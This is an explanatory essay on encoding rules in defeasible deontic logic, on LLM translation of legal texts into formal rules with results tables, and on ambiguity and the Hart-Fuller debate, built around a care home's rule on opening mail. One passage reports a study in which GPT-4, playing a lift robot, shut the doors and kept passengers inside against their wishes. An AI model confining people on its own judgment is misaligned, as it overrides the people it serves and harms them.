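2. It collects every rule for "not *c*", including permissions and defeaters.
3. For each of these, it shows either that a condition fails or that a stronger rule for *c* applies. Only an obligation rule can beat a permission or a defeater.

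To prove P(*c*), the program starts from a permission rule and has to counter only the obligations not to do *c*. Permission to open a letter and permission to leave it shut can therefore both hold. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) compares the procedure to an argument in which a claim stands only if every counterargument is answered. Governatori and colleagues show that computing all the conclusions takes time proportional to the size of the rule set.

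Neither Ross's paradox nor permission explosion can arise in this system, because the language has no "or" and a conclusion is a single atom (a basic predicate for one fact or action) or its negation. "You may have tea or coffee" becomes two permission rules. However, "Staff must log a parcel in the book or on the tablet" has no direct translation, so the designer has to introduce an atom such as logged(m) and define elsewhere what counts as logging.

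### The rule about mail

"Staff may not open a resident's mail unless the resident asks them to" becomes two rules and a ranking:

```
r1: staff(s), mail(m)               ⇒O  not open(s, m)
r2: staff(s), mail(m), asked(s, m)  ⇒P  open(s, m)
r2 > r1
```

Here mail(m) means that m is a resident's mail, and asked(s, m) means that the resident has asked s to open it. We assume that the home has decided to treat the agent as staff.

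If nobody has asked, the facts are staff(agent) and mail(letter):

1. The conditions of r1 hold, so r1 supports O(not open).
2. The only rule on the other side is r2, and it doesn't apply, because asked(agent, letter) isn't among the facts.
3. This proves O(not open), and the agent leaves the letter shut.

If Mrs Hale then asks the agent to open the letter, asked(agent, letter) joins the facts:

1. r1 still supports O(not open), but r2 now applies and no obligation rule outranks it. The program can no longer prove the prohibition.
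2. r2 supports P(open). The only obligation to the contrary comes from r1, which r2 outranks.
3. This proves P(open), and the agent may open the letter.

If the agent hasn't recorded a request, the logic treats it as never made, much as the British Nationality Act program treated an exception as false if it couldn't prove it. For mail this is the safer default. It also makes the whole case depend solely on whether Mrs Hale asked, which the logic can't check.

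### After a mistake

Suppose the home also wants anyone who wrongly opens a letter to tell the resident. A contrary-to-duty rule can have both the prohibition and the violation as conditions:

```
r3: O(not open(s, m)), open(s, m)  ⇒O  tell(s, m)
```

If the agent opens Mrs Hale's letter by mistake, open(agent, letter) becomes a fact. The program can still prove O(not open), because violating an obligation doesn't cancel it. Both conditions of r3 then hold, so the agent has to tell her. If she had asked it to open the letter, r2 would have removed the prohibition, and r3 wouldn't have applied.

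Governatori and colleagues prefer to put an obligation and its remedy into one rule, with the symbol ⊗ between them:

```
staff(s), mail(m)  ⇒O  not open(s, m) ⊗ tell(s, m)
```

In a chain of obligations, the second applies if the first is in force and somebody breaks it. A chain differs from a set of separate rules in what counts as compliance. In an example from Governatori and colleagues, a customer has to pay an invoice within seven days, or else pay 5% interest, or else 10%. A customer who ends up paying the 10% has violated two rules if each step is a separate rule, but has complied to a lower degree if the steps form a chain. Governatori and colleagues regard the chain's result as legally right.

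Their reading makes sense for interest on a late payment, where the seller gets the compensation set out in the contract. It is less convincing for an Australian ban on lending without a licence, which they also formalise as a chain ending in a civil penalty. The same section of the law also provides for up to two years in prison, and few people would say that a lender who pays the fine has complied. Opening someone's mail seems closer to the lending ban. A manager would probably want the violation on record even if the agent apologised, which is a reason to use r3.

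The chain also requires the agent to record that each letter is still sealed. Under the 2012 paper's definition, an obligation counts as unfulfilled unless its fulfilment is among the facts, so without that record the chain would oblige the agent to confess to opening letters that nobody has opened. Rule r3 avoids this problem because it applies only if open(s, m) is a fact.

### Whether "unless" grants a permission

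r2 turns the "unless" clause into a permission, but the English sentence could also mean only that the prohibition ends when the resident asks. Governatori and colleagues discuss a similar rule, which bans U-turns at traffic lights unless there is a "U-turn permitted" sign. If the exception is an obligation rule that overrides the ban, drivers who see the sign have to make a U-turn. They propose a defeater or a permission rule instead. They count both as explicit permissions, and the main difference they draw is that only a permission rule can list several permissions in order of preference.

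A designer could also write the exception into the ban itself, as "staff(s), mail(m), not asked(s, m) ⇒O not open(s, m)". This ends the prohibition without granting anything. To see the difference, add an invented rule that nobody may open incoming mail during an outbreak of infection, and leave it unranked:

| Form of the exception | Agent doesn't know whether the resident asked | Resident asked | Resident asked during an outbreak |
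|---|---|---|---|
| Permission rule (r2) | prohibited | permitted | neither prohibited nor explicitly permitted |
| Defeater | prohibited | not prohibited | not prohibited |
| Condition inside the ban | not prohibited | not prohibited | prohibited |

A condition inside the ban gives the best answer during an outbreak, since a resident's request presumably doesn't override infection control. But it gives the worst answer when the agent doesn't know whether the resident asked, because the ban applies only if "not asked" is among the facts. A permission rule seems the better choice for a handbook, because it keeps the agent cautious when it lacks information, and the designer can handle outbreaks by ranking the outbreak rule above r2.

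Horner and colleagues, who tested whether language models can produce such rules automatically, make the same choice for an Australian telecommunications code. Their formalisation has a general ban on closing a customer's complaint and separate permissions to close one, for example if the customer consents. They mark a version of the ban as faulty because it lists the absence of every exception, when the permissions already cover those exceptions.

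Without the ranking of r2 over r1, a request would still block the prohibition, but the program couldn't prove P(open). Opening the letter would be only weakly permitted, meaning that no provable norm prohibits it. A strong permission comes from a norm that grants it. SDL can't make this distinction, so it has no category for actions that the rules don't address.

Reading the postcard lying face up on the table is weakly permitted if the handbook doesn't mention postcards. A designer could let the agent act on weak permissions but require strong permission for anything that belongs to a resident. The agent would then leave the postcard unread and open Mrs Hale's letter only when she asked.

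Some unstated permissions follow from stated ones. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* discusses dynamic permission, an idea from earlier work, under which an action is permitted if prohibiting it would prevent people from using an explicit permission. For example, if the home lets the agent read sealed letters aloud to residents who ask, it can't coherently forbid the agent to open those letters. An agent that made such inferences freely could grant itself many permissions, so a designer might prefer to have it propose them to the manager.

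### Conflicts without a ranking

Obligations can't directly conflict in SDL, because O(*p*) rules out O(not *p*). Dropping that principle isn't enough to allow conflicts, because SDL also combines O(*p*) and O(not *p*) into O(*p* and not *p*). Everything follows from a contradiction, so inheritance then makes every action obligatory.

Defeasible deontic logic avoids this by drawing no conclusion. In an example from Governatori and colleagues, one rule forbids vehicles to enter a park and another requires them to enter in an emergency. If both rules apply and neither outranks the other, the program can't prove either obligation. Entering and staying out are then both weakly permitted, much as clashing ideals permit either action in Kratzer's analysis. The result looks the same as if no rule covered the park, so the agent has to check separately whether rules conflict.

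Conflicting obligations are often easy to rank. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch but has to rush a choking child to hospital knows which duty comes first. In a handbook, phrases such as "subject to" or "despite" may also establish which rule takes priority. In a true dilemma, such as incompatible promises to two friends, neither obligation overrides the other, and any ranking a designer adds is a moral decision rather than an interpretation of the text.

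Other logics keep both of the conflicting obligations and weaken the reasoning instead, for example by dropping the rule that combines separate obligations into one. *Deontic Logic* points out that this can block harmless inferences too. Suppose someone has made conflicting promises about meeting Jones, and also ought to visit Tom and, if she visits him, to give him a letter. She plainly ought to give Tom the letter, but the weakened logics can't derive this. Adaptive logics restrict the reasoning only for the obligations that conflict.

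Most of these systems look for conflicts between obligations to do and not to do the same thing, but many real conflicts depend on circumstances. For example, an agent may have to take Mrs Hale to chapel at ten and stay with another resident until half past ten. These obligations aren't opposites, so defeasible deontic logic derives both without detecting a conflict. The conflict appears only when the agent tries to plan its morning, because it would have to be in two places at the same time.

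## Translating text into formal rules with language models

Someone who knows defeasible deontic logic could write the two rules about mail in a few minutes, but a whole law or handbook takes far longer. Horner and colleagues repeat an anecdote from large coding projects that an experienced coder can formalise only four or five pages a day. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) adds that the burnout rate is very high.

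In *An Experimental Analysis of the Legal Coding Process*, Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) timed 14 people as they translated seven Italian legal texts into defeasible deontic logic by hand. They averaged about four seconds per character, or roughly two hours for a page of 1,800 characters. At that rate, the Italian Criminal Code would take 485 hours, or 2,813 hours including finding, coding and running test cases. These 14 were the better coders, since the other 16 participants had failed to complete a first round accurately.

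A 30-page staff handbook would therefore take about 60 hours, and each yearly revision would add to that. A language model can write a draft in minutes, so most of the remaining work is finding and correcting its mistakes.

### From a passage to a set of rules

Horner and colleagues tested their method on the Australian Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code, which sets out how phone and internet companies must treat customers, including how they handle complaints. Their pipeline has five steps:

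1. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, splits the text into short passages called snippets. An article of the code can run to four or five pages, and a model that receives too much at once loses details. If the snippets are too short, however, it is harder to reuse atoms. The compromise was to split lists of more than two items and leave shorter ones whole.
2. The model under test chooses atoms for the facts and actions in a snippet. It has to keep them simple, so an urgent complaint becomes complaint(X) and urgent(X), not urgentComplaint(X).
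3. It arranges the atoms into if-then rules. A comma between conditions means "and". For "or", the model has to write separate rules, and each rule has exactly one conclusion.
4. It labels the conclusion as an obligation [O], a permission [P] or a prohibition [F].
5. It writes the rules in XML, a format that other software can read.

A single prompt covers the last four steps and includes three worked examples. Horner and colleagues found that the output varied between runs even with the models on their least random settings. A care home should therefore check one translation and keep it, instead of having the agent retranslate the handbook each morning.

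In this format, the rule about mail would look roughly like this, with a minus sign for "not":

```
mail(X)            =>  [O] -openMail(X)
mail(X), asked(X)  =>  [P] openMail(X)
```

Every atom has to end in "(X)", so the rules have only one variable, whereas the handwritten version had *s* for the member of staff and *m* for the item of mail. This means asked(X) no longer records whom the resident asked. If Mrs Hale asked the night nurse to open a letter, these rules would let the agent open it too. A care home's rules need more than one variable, though one may be enough for a company dealing with one complaint at a time.

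### One clause and its errors

Under one clause of the code, a company may close a complaint only if the customer consents or the company has complied with clause (c), (d) or (e). The correct translation has five rules:

```
complaint(X)                      =>  [O] -closeComplaint(X)
complaint(X), consentConsumer(X)  =>  [P] closeComplaint(X)
complaint(X), complied8.2.1.c(X)  =>  [P] closeComplaint(X)
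complaint(X), complied8.2.1.d(X)  =>  [P] closeComplaint(X)
complaint(X), complied8.2.1.e(X)  =>  [P] closeComplaint(X)
```

The first rule forbids closing a complaint by default, and each of the others provides an exception. The models made several kinds of error in translating such clauses. The example of "and" for "or" below is invented, but the others come from the study:

| Error | Faulty output | Effect |
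|---|---|---|
| Missing default prohibition | only the four permissions | nothing forbids closing any complaint |
| "And" for "or" | one permission that requires consent and compliance with (c), (d) and (e) | consent alone is not enough |
| Wrong deontic label | consent ⇒ [O] close | the company has to close the complaint once the customer consents |
| Superfluous preconditions | no consent, no compliance with (c), (d) or (e) ⇒ [F] close | the ban applies only if the company can establish all four negative facts |
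| Invented condition | the company has informed the customer of the resolution ⇒ [P] close | the company gains an exception that the clause doesn't contain |
| Circular rule | the company closes the complaint without consent ⇒ [O] close | the duty arises only once the company has already done the act |

The extra preconditions, which Horner and colleagues describe as unnecessary, are also harmful for the same reason that a "not asked" condition is harmful inside the ban on opening mail. Early prompts produced the wrong label and the circular rule, and changes to the prompt removed both.

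Even the correct translation is incomplete for an agent, because the pipeline doesn't rank rules. The researchers left ranking out because it seldom came up in their data. Without ranking, consent in the rule about mail blocks the ban but doesn't establish a permission.

One of the worked examples in the prompt is also questionable. Its clause forbids companies to disclose personal information unless the customer consents or disclosure is required to manage a complaint with the industry ombudsman. The sample answer makes disclosure obligatory whenever the ombudsman requests it. The clause only permits disclosure in such cases, although a separate duty to disclose may well exist. A model that copied this pattern could turn a resident's request about her mail into an order.

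### How the study scored translations

The researchers asked six questions about each translation. The first was whether the rules covered everything in the snippet. The other five were whether each rule was syntactically valid, had the right meaning, had the right deontic label, had appropriate preconditions, and used clear and consistent atom names. A rule that failed one question automatically failed the later ones.

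Write Q2(*r*) to Q6(*r*) for the answers about rule *r*, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The score of a snippet *l* is then:

- S(*l*) = *m*(*l*) × the average over its rules of (Q2(*r*) + Q3(*r*) + Q4(*r*) + Q5(*r*) + Q6(*r*)) / 5
- *m*(*l*) = 1 if the translation is complete, and 0.5 if it is not

Suppose a model translates the clause about closing complaints perfectly, except that it adds unnecessary preconditions to the ban. The ban passes three of its five questions and scores 0.6, so the snippet scores (4 × 1 + 0.6) / 5 = 0.92. If the model leaves out the ban, the snippet scores 0.5. A score of 0.92 seems high for a ban that fails whenever information is missing. A stricter version of the measure gives credit only for perfect snippets, so both translations score zero under it.

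### Results

Horner and colleagues also compared the output with a gold standard of 52 rules and 69 atoms, which experts had written for the same part of the code. A generated rule fully matched if both its conditions and its conclusion had the same meaning as those of an expert's rule. These are some of the results:

| Method | Rules generated | Full matches | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
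| GPT-4o, one snippet at a time | 47 | 32 | 68.1% | 61.5% |
| o3, one snippet at a time | 57 | 36 | 63.2% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4o, all snippets at once | 36 | 29 | 80.6% | 55.8% |
| o4-mini, all snippets at once | 47 | 36 | 76.6% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4o after fine-tuning | 45 | 36 | 80.0% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 for atoms, then GPT-4o for rules | 44 | 29 | 65.9% | 55.8% |

GPT-4o had the highest precision when it received all the snippets at once, but it missed many rules. Three other methods shared the highest recall. Fine-tuned GPT-4o was the best compromise between precision and recall, although 16 of the experts' 52 rules still had no full match. Another five of its rules had the right conclusion but the wrong conditions.

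Every deontic label was correct in these experiments, even on atoms the experts had not used. This is encouraging, but the code is an easy test of labels because its sections typically open with "A Supplier must take the following actions". The result provides little evidence of how accurate the labels would be on sentences with "may not".

The test was also small, with 22 snippets, and fine-tuning gave GPT-4o only four more full matches. The researchers had corrected their prompt after seeing errors on the clause about closing complaints, which is in the test set, so the models might do worse on an unfamiliar text.

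Some of the models' apparent errors, however, came from problems with the gold standard. One clause requires a company to explain how it prioritises complaints if a customer is unhappy with the timeframes or wants a complaint treated as urgent. The experts formalised only the first condition, so models that included both lost precision for the second, although the text supports it. Models also lost precision when they split one expert rule into several equivalent ones, because each expert rule could match only one generated rule. For one snippet, the experts wrote three rules and the models typically wrote six.

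### Comparison with an earlier pipeline

Dragoni, Villata, Rizzi and Governatori had worked on the same code in *Combining Natural Language Processing Approaches for Rule Extraction from Legal Documents* (2017). Their pipeline relied on fixed parsing rules and human supervision. According to Horner and colleagues, it gave reasonable results only after many iterations, was sensitive to the format of the text, and didn't save much time.

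Dragoni and his co-authors reported 24 full matches, with a precision of 58.5% and a recall of 66.7%. Fine-tuned GPT-4o looks better on both measures, but the two studies counted the gold standard differently. The earlier study reported 36 rules and 65 atoms for these sections, while the later one reported 52 rules and 69 atoms. With 36 rules, GPT-4o's 36 matches would give a recall of 100%, which is plainly wrong. With 52 rules, Dragoni's 24 matches would give a recall of 46%, but a team that counted more expert rules might also have counted more matches.

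The older pipeline recalled 90.8% of the atoms, compared with 84.1% for the best language model. It was slightly behind on labels, with 47 of 49 correct. Horner's team claims only that the two approaches perform similarly, which seems right. The practical advantage of the language models is that they need a prompt and a few examples instead of a set of parsing rules.

### Consistent names for atoms

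Most of the remaining problems came from inconsistent names for the atoms. The experts used resolvable15Days(X) throughout for a complaint that a company can resolve within 15 days. The models wrote resolveIn15Days(X) in one snippet, resolvedBy15Days(X) in another and cannotResolveIn15Days(X) in a third. A reasoning program treats these as separate symbols, and it would not detect that the last one contradicts the others because the "not" is inside the name.

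Suppose that translating one page of the care home's handbook produces the atom asked(X), and translating another produces a duty to log a letter if requestedOpening(X) holds. When Mrs Hale asks the agent to open a letter, it records asked(letter) and opens the letter, but never logs it because the logging rule uses a different atom. People make such mistakes too. In a hand-coded example from Cristani and colleagues, one rule contains the atom "basic_punishment" and the next contains "basic_punishement", so a program that ran the rules as printed would not connect the punishment with its prison term.

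References between clauses fail in the same way. The models created atoms for compliance with clauses (c), (d) and (e), but did not use them when they translated those clauses. No rule could then establish compliance, so consent was the only way to close a complaint.

Horner and colleagues tried several remedies:

- They included all the previous translations in the prompt. Scores fell slightly, perhaps because the extra text overwhelmed the models.
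- They listed only the previous atoms. The models reused more of them, but often where they didn't belong, so the researchers abandoned this method.
- They gave the models all the snippets at once. Reuse rose slightly, but the models often merged facts that needed separate rules. The effect on full matches varied, with o4-mini rising from 30 to 36 and DeepSeek-R1 falling from 31 to 23.
- They had one model extract the atoms and another write the rules. This did worse than the best single-prompt methods. Changing the second model made little difference, from which the researchers inferred that most errors came from the extraction of atoms.
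- They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 44 snippets from other parts of the code. With two of the three settings, one epoch (a single pass through the training examples) improved the scores. Further epochs lowered them, a sign that the model was fitting the examples too closely.

In a later version of the study, under a new title, the team added a refinement step to the two-stage pipeline, made the scoring stricter and included newer models.

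People who code laws by hand use naming conventions. In *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology*, coders fit each phrase into one of five patterns, such as subject-predicate-object, so that "copyright subsists in the work" becomes Copyright_Subsist_Work. The patterns reduce variation but don't eliminate it, because some phrases fit more than one. For example, "the author was a qualified person" can become either Author_Was_Qualified_Person or Qualified_Person_Author.

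Conventions also conflict over whether to combine an adjective and its noun. Cristani and colleagues tell coders to write them as one atom, such as divorced_spouse, while the prompt for the telecommunications code requires two separate atoms. Either convention works if everyone follows it. Cristani's team also recommends a shared glossary that lists synonyms and opposites. This would suit a care home, where a designer could define a few dozen atoms in advance and require approval before the model adds another. Nobody seems to have tested this on a handbook, and the failed experiment with a list of earlier atoms is a reason for caution.

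### Other logics

Language models can also translate norms into logics that lack a ranking of rules. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) includes a medical case with one reason to give a treatment, one reason against it, and a further fact that undercuts the reason against. Defeasible logic can express this naturally, but the researchers used a dyadic deontic logic. The language model rephrased the explanation to say that the reason for treatment takes precedence when the further fact holds. It then expressed this preference as a conditional obligation to treat, which let the logic derive the right answer.

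The rephrasing was clever, but it moved part of the reasoning out of the logic. The proof shows that the obligation follows from the formula, but it doesn't show whether the text supports that preference. If a model decided in the same way to put a resident's request ahead of infection control, the proof would look just as sound.

At the *International Workshop on Translating Natural Legal Language into Formal Representations* (2025), other researchers translated traffic rules into Prolog. Steffes and Sasdelli discussed negated conditionals as a challenge for language models. For example, a handbook might say, "It is not the case that staff may open a letter if it is marked urgent." In classical logic, the negation of "if *p*, then *q*" is "*p* and not *q*", so a literal translation would imply that the letter is marked urgent. The writer meant only that an urgent mark doesn't create an exception,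 which may require no new rule in defeasible deontic logic.

### Checking a translation

A program can easily check whether a rule is well formed, but not whether it means the same as the original sentence. One way to check the meaning is "mirroring", which Sileno and Marino (2025) describe in *Testing Modelling Fitness of Normative Specification Languages for LLMs*. A model translates a text into a formal specification and then back into ordinary language, and the test is whether the final text means the same as the original. They developed the method for notations they could not connect to a reasoning program.

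Mirroring would suit a care home manager, who can read English but not logic, but it can hide missing prohibitions. If a model leaves out the ban on opening mail, the remaining rule comes back as "Staff may open a resident's mail if the resident asks them to." Most readers would take "if" to mean "only if", so the translation would look correct although nothing in it forbids opening the mail. Atom names can also hide errors. A model that invented the atom openMailWithoutBeingAsked(X) could translate it back into perfect English, but a reasoning program could not connect it to asked(X).

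Test cases reveal the missing ban. In Cristani and colleagues' method, a person decides what should happen in a scenario, a program applies the rules to it, and any difference between the two results prompts a review. For the mail rule, the manager could write down what the agent should do if the resident has asked, if she has refused, and if there is no record. Without the ban, the program would derive no prohibition in the last two cases, and the manager would see the mistake.

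Errors averaged 6% in that experiment, and the coders corrected most of them almost immediately. But the same people had coded both the laws and the scenarios, which the researchers acknowledge probably lowered the figure. Scenarios also reveal errors only in the provisions they test. The hand-coded homicide article sets the sentence at exactly 21 years, although the Italian text makes 21 years the minimum. The published scenario could not expose this mistake because it concerns a man who poisons his brother, for which the penalty is life imprisonment.

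*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) compares several formalisations of the same legal provision by the conclusions they give in individual cases. This avoids penalising a translation merely because its rules look different from an expert's. It could also save the manager time, because a designer could have several models translate the handbook and show her only the cases in which their rules disagree. For example, a translation with a separate permission and one with "not asked" inside the ban would disagree when the agent has no record of whether the resident asked.

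Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because they may share a mistake. If they had all learned from the same worked example to turn exceptions into obligations, every translation would require the agent to open Mrs Hale's letter as soon as she asked, and comparing the translations would not reveal the error.

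## Ambiguity, vague terms and dependence on context

Two translations of the same handbook may disagree because one contains a mistake or because the handbook supports both. Even after a program has correctly interpreted "may not" as a prohibition, the rule "Staff may not open a resident's mail unless the resident asks them to" leaves open four kinds of question that a better parser wouldn't answer.

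| Problem | Question about the rule | Why parsing doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Structural ambiguity | If Mrs Hale asks one carer, may another open the letter? | The sentence allows both answers |
| Vagueness | Is a pharmacy leaflet mail? | "Mail" has no sharp boundary |
| Unforeseen case | May staff open a parcel that is leaking medicine? | The author never thought about it |
| Unstated exception | Mrs Hale is unconscious, and a paramedic needs the list of medicines in her hospital letter. May staff open it? | Almost everyone would say yes, but the exception isn't in the text |

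### Two structures for one sentence

"Them" in the rule refers to the staff, either one by one or as a group. The exception therefore has two translations:

```
one by one:  staff(s), mail(m), asked(s, m)            ⇒P  open(s, m)
as a group:  staff(s), staff(t), mail(m), asked(t, m)  ⇒P  open(s, m)
```

If Mrs Hale asks the night nurse to open a letter, the agent may open it only under the group version. English plurals allow both versions, and the manager who wrote the sentence may not have noticed the difference.

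Other ambiguities concern which words belong together. Suppose the handbook also contains the rule "Staff may not open letters and parcels from the pharmacy". If "from the pharmacy" describes only the parcels, the rule bans staff from opening any letter, including a birthday card. If it describes both, the rule doesn't cover the birthday card. A parser can list the two structures and rank them by how often similar ones occur in other texts, but this ranking is weak evidence of what this manager meant.

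The number of possible readings grows quickly. Layman Allen and Charles Saxon, who studied the logic of legal drafting, found 48 interpretations of a provision only two sentences long. Most readers notice one or two, because their knowledge of the setting rules out the rest. A language model can draw on some of the same knowledge and will often produce the sensible reading. But its output probably won't indicate that other readings exist unless the designer asks for alternatives.

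### Vague terms, new cases and missing exceptions

The word "mail" clearly covers a sealed letter but not a newspaper in the lounge. A pharmacy leaflet with a resident's name on it is a borderline case, and learning more about the leaflet wouldn't settle whether it is mail. The manager could reduce the vagueness by defining mail as "any letter, card or parcel that a postal service or courier delivers for a resident". That would exclude e-mail, and probably an envelope that a neighbour pushes under the door.

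The philosopher Friedrich Waismann used "open texture" for a problem that remains after such repairs. A term can be precise for every case people have met so far and still be unsettled for a new one. If a manager wrote the rule in 1975, uncertainty about whether it covers e-mail is open texture, because the manager couldn't have had a view about e-mail. The same uncertainty in a rule written today is ordinary vagueness, because the manager could have said whether e-mail counts.

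The leaking parcel is clearly mail, and nobody has asked the staff to open it, so the rule as written forbids them to. It is unclear whether the manager would want that result. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives a stranger example, in which GPT-4 played a robot that operates a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. Passengers had mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple who seemed unaware of it wanted to go to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside for their own safety. It later released them on the grounds that keeping them longer might do more harm than good.

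An unstated exception is different because the author would grant it immediately. If asked about the unconscious resident, the manager would say that of course staff should open the hospital letter. Defeasible deontic logic can represent this exception as easily as the one about requests, but only once somebody has written it down, and nobody can list every such exception in advance. American courts have a partial substitute in the absurdity doctrine, which He and colleagues describe as allowing a court to disregard or modify a provision if applying it would produce a result that no reasonable person could endorse. The doctrine would cover the paramedic but probably not the leaking parcel, since a reasonable manager might prefer staff to put the parcel in a plastic bag and fetch the resident.

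### No vehicles in the park

The best-known debate on these problems began in 1958, when *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, discussed a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases. Logic can't classify the debatable cases, so somebody has to decide whether a bicycle should count as a vehicle for this rule, and may consider the rule's aims.

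Lon Fuller replied in the same year, in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, that readers need to know a rule's purpose even in core cases. He imagined local patriots who want to put a military truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is in working order, so it is clearly a vehicle, yet it isn't obvious that the rule applies to it. His other example is a rule against sleeping in a railway station. One man is waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning and has nodded off sitting upright. Another has brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but hasn't fallen asleep yet. The wording covers only the first man, although the rule seems aimed at the second.

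Hart later granted that a rule's obvious purpose can settle cases that its words leave open. The remaining disagreement is about how often purpose should override clear words. Frederick Schauer, who defended the textual side, argued that a rule is useful partly because people apply it without reopening its justification each time. For example, a carer who may open a letter whenever she thinks privacy isn't at stake is hardly following a rule.

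Fuller's approach is attractive because it lets the agent apply a rule according to its purpose. If the rule about mail protects privacy, it should cover a resident's e-mail, whatever the dictionary definition of "mail". But a rule can have more than one purpose, and the manager may also have wanted to protect staff from accusations of theft. An agent that films itself opening every envelope would guard against such accusations but further invade residents' privacy. Neither purpose appears in the rule's wording, so someone has to tell the agent which one matters.

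Experiments suggest that people use both a rule's wording and its purpose to judge whether an act breaks it, but give more weight to the wording. In *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2020), Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida asked people whether various acts broke a rule, and varied whether each act went against the rule's text, its purpose or both. The text had the stronger effect on their answers, but the effect of purpose was larger under conditions that encouraged quick, spontaneous judgments.

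*Coordination and Expertise Foster Legal Textualism* (Hannikainen et al., 2022) found the same preference for wording across 15 countries, though its strength varied considerably. Legal experts followed the text more closely than laypeople. In a game where two players had to give the same answer without communicating, the incentive to coordinate pushed participants further towards the literal meaning. This makes sense because two strangers can both see the words but may have different ideas of what the rule is for.

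Participants in both studies judged whether an act violates a rule, and people can think that an act violates a rule and still approve of it. So the results are consistent with an agent that opens the leaking parcel, records a violation and tells Mrs Hale, which is the purpose of the contrary-to-duty rule about opened letters. They don't imply that the agent should leave the parcel leaking.

### Working out what an instruction refers to

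An agent may also need norms to understand other sentences. For example, two sealed letters are on a table, one addressed to Mrs Hale and one to Mr Doyle, and Mrs Hale says to the agent, "Open that letter for me, please." Her words could refer to either letter. The agent must not open someone's mail unless they ask, and Mr Doyle hasn't asked, so Mrs Hale presumably means her own.

*Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can make such inferences. In its opening example, someone in a shared kitchen asks an assistant for "a mug" when one mug is clean and two contain leftover coffee. The speaker almost certainly wants the clean one, unless people are washing up after an event, when she may well want a dirty one.

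The researchers wrote 120 short scenes, each with an ambiguous request, and 210 people chose the object or objects they thought the speaker meant. The researchers kept the 51 scenes in which the object favoured by a norm got the most votes or tied for the most. They then generated 9,000 scenes by varying the objects and settings in these 51. The scenes covered seven norms, such as serving with clean items and not clearing away things that someone is using, and two conflicts between norms.

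| Information given to the model | Average of 12 models | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the scene | 45% | 57.0% |
| Description and formal version | 44% | 59.6% |
| Description, formal version and list of norms | 71% | 99.6% |

The formal version listed every object and its properties in Prolog, so that nothing about the scene was unclear. It made almost no difference on average. The list of norms made a large difference, so Abrams and colleagues conclude that the models lack knowledge of such norms but can follow them when somebody states them.

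The second half of that conclusion is well supported, at least for GPT-4.1. But the list contained the norms the researchers had used to determine the correct answers, which partly explains the score of 99.6%. The claim about missing knowledge is weaker because people didn't agree much either. Even in the 51 selected scenes, they chose only the expected object in about half of their responses and chose it along with others in another third. Agreement between them ranged from slight to worse than chance, depending on the norm. A model that scores 57% may therefore know as much about kitchens as people do.

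The models also couldn't ask clarifying questions, because the researchers deliberately tested what can be inferred from one message. An agent in a care home, by contrast, can hold up an envelope and ask whether it is the right one.

### Three coders and the Copyright Act

If a sentence has several defensible readings, two careful experts may formalise it differently. An Australian experiment from late 2020 gives some idea of how much their versions can differ. *Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2021) reports the preliminary results, and the same team's *Encoding legislation* contains the full figures.

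Three legally trained research assistants translated parts of the Copyright Act into defeasible deontic logic. In the first week, each worked alone on the exceptions for fair dealing, such as copying for research or study. In the second week, they first met for two hours to agree on names for the main atoms, then worked alone on the provisions about owners' rights and infringement. They had up to seven and a half hours each week.

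A program compared their files by matching strings of characters. For two coders with sets of rules A and B, the similarity is the number of shared rules divided by the average size of the two sets:

- similarity(A, B) = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The researchers then cleaned up the files by hand, for instance by standardising capital letters and verb tenses and by repairing rules that wouldn't run, and compared them again. These are the averages over the three pairs of coders:

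| | Week 1, no shared vocabulary | Week 2, agreed vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, as submitted | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Atoms, after clean-up | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after clean-up | 16.85% | 38.72% |

In the second week, for example, one coder wrote 43 rules and another wrote 24. The similarity between the two sets after clean-up was 35.82%, which corresponds to 12 shared rules.

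Horner and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that agreement on the meaning of rules was about 3% in the first phase and 26 to 53% in the second. The second range is right for the cleaned-up files, where the three pairs scored between 26.87% and 53.49%. The 3% doesn't match any result from the first week, when the average after clean-up was 16.85%. The only figure near 3% comes from one pair's uncorrected files in the second week. None of these numbers measures agreement on meaning, because the clean-up mostly concerned syntax and the program still compared strings.

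This makes the experiment hard to interpret. "If A or B, then C" can be written as one rule or two, and a string comparison treats the two versions as different even though they always give the same result. So the coders' real agreement was probably higher than 38.72%. But they were colleagues on the same project, and strangers might have agreed less. The meeting may not be the only reason agreement improved in the second week, because the provisions also changed. A list of an owner's exclusive rights may be easier to code consistently than the exceptions for fair dealing.

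Some differences between the coders did affect meaning. The Act lists matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether a use for research or study is fair. Under the Australian approach to interpretation, "shall" here creates an obligation, but one of the three coders recorded the matters as plain facts. The coders also differed in level of detail, with one using a single atom for "research or study" and another splitting it into eight. An Australian court has considered research and study separately, so the single atom may lose a legally important distinction.

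Any gold standard written by one expert, or by one team that has settled its differences, contains choices of this kind. Horner and colleagues accept that every formalisation is an interpretation. They add that some jurisdictions may have no true gold standard, because only the courts can interpret a provision authoritatively, and they do so only when it comes before them in a dispute. A system that matches 70% of an expert's rules may therefore have misread the other 30%, or may have read them as a second expert would.

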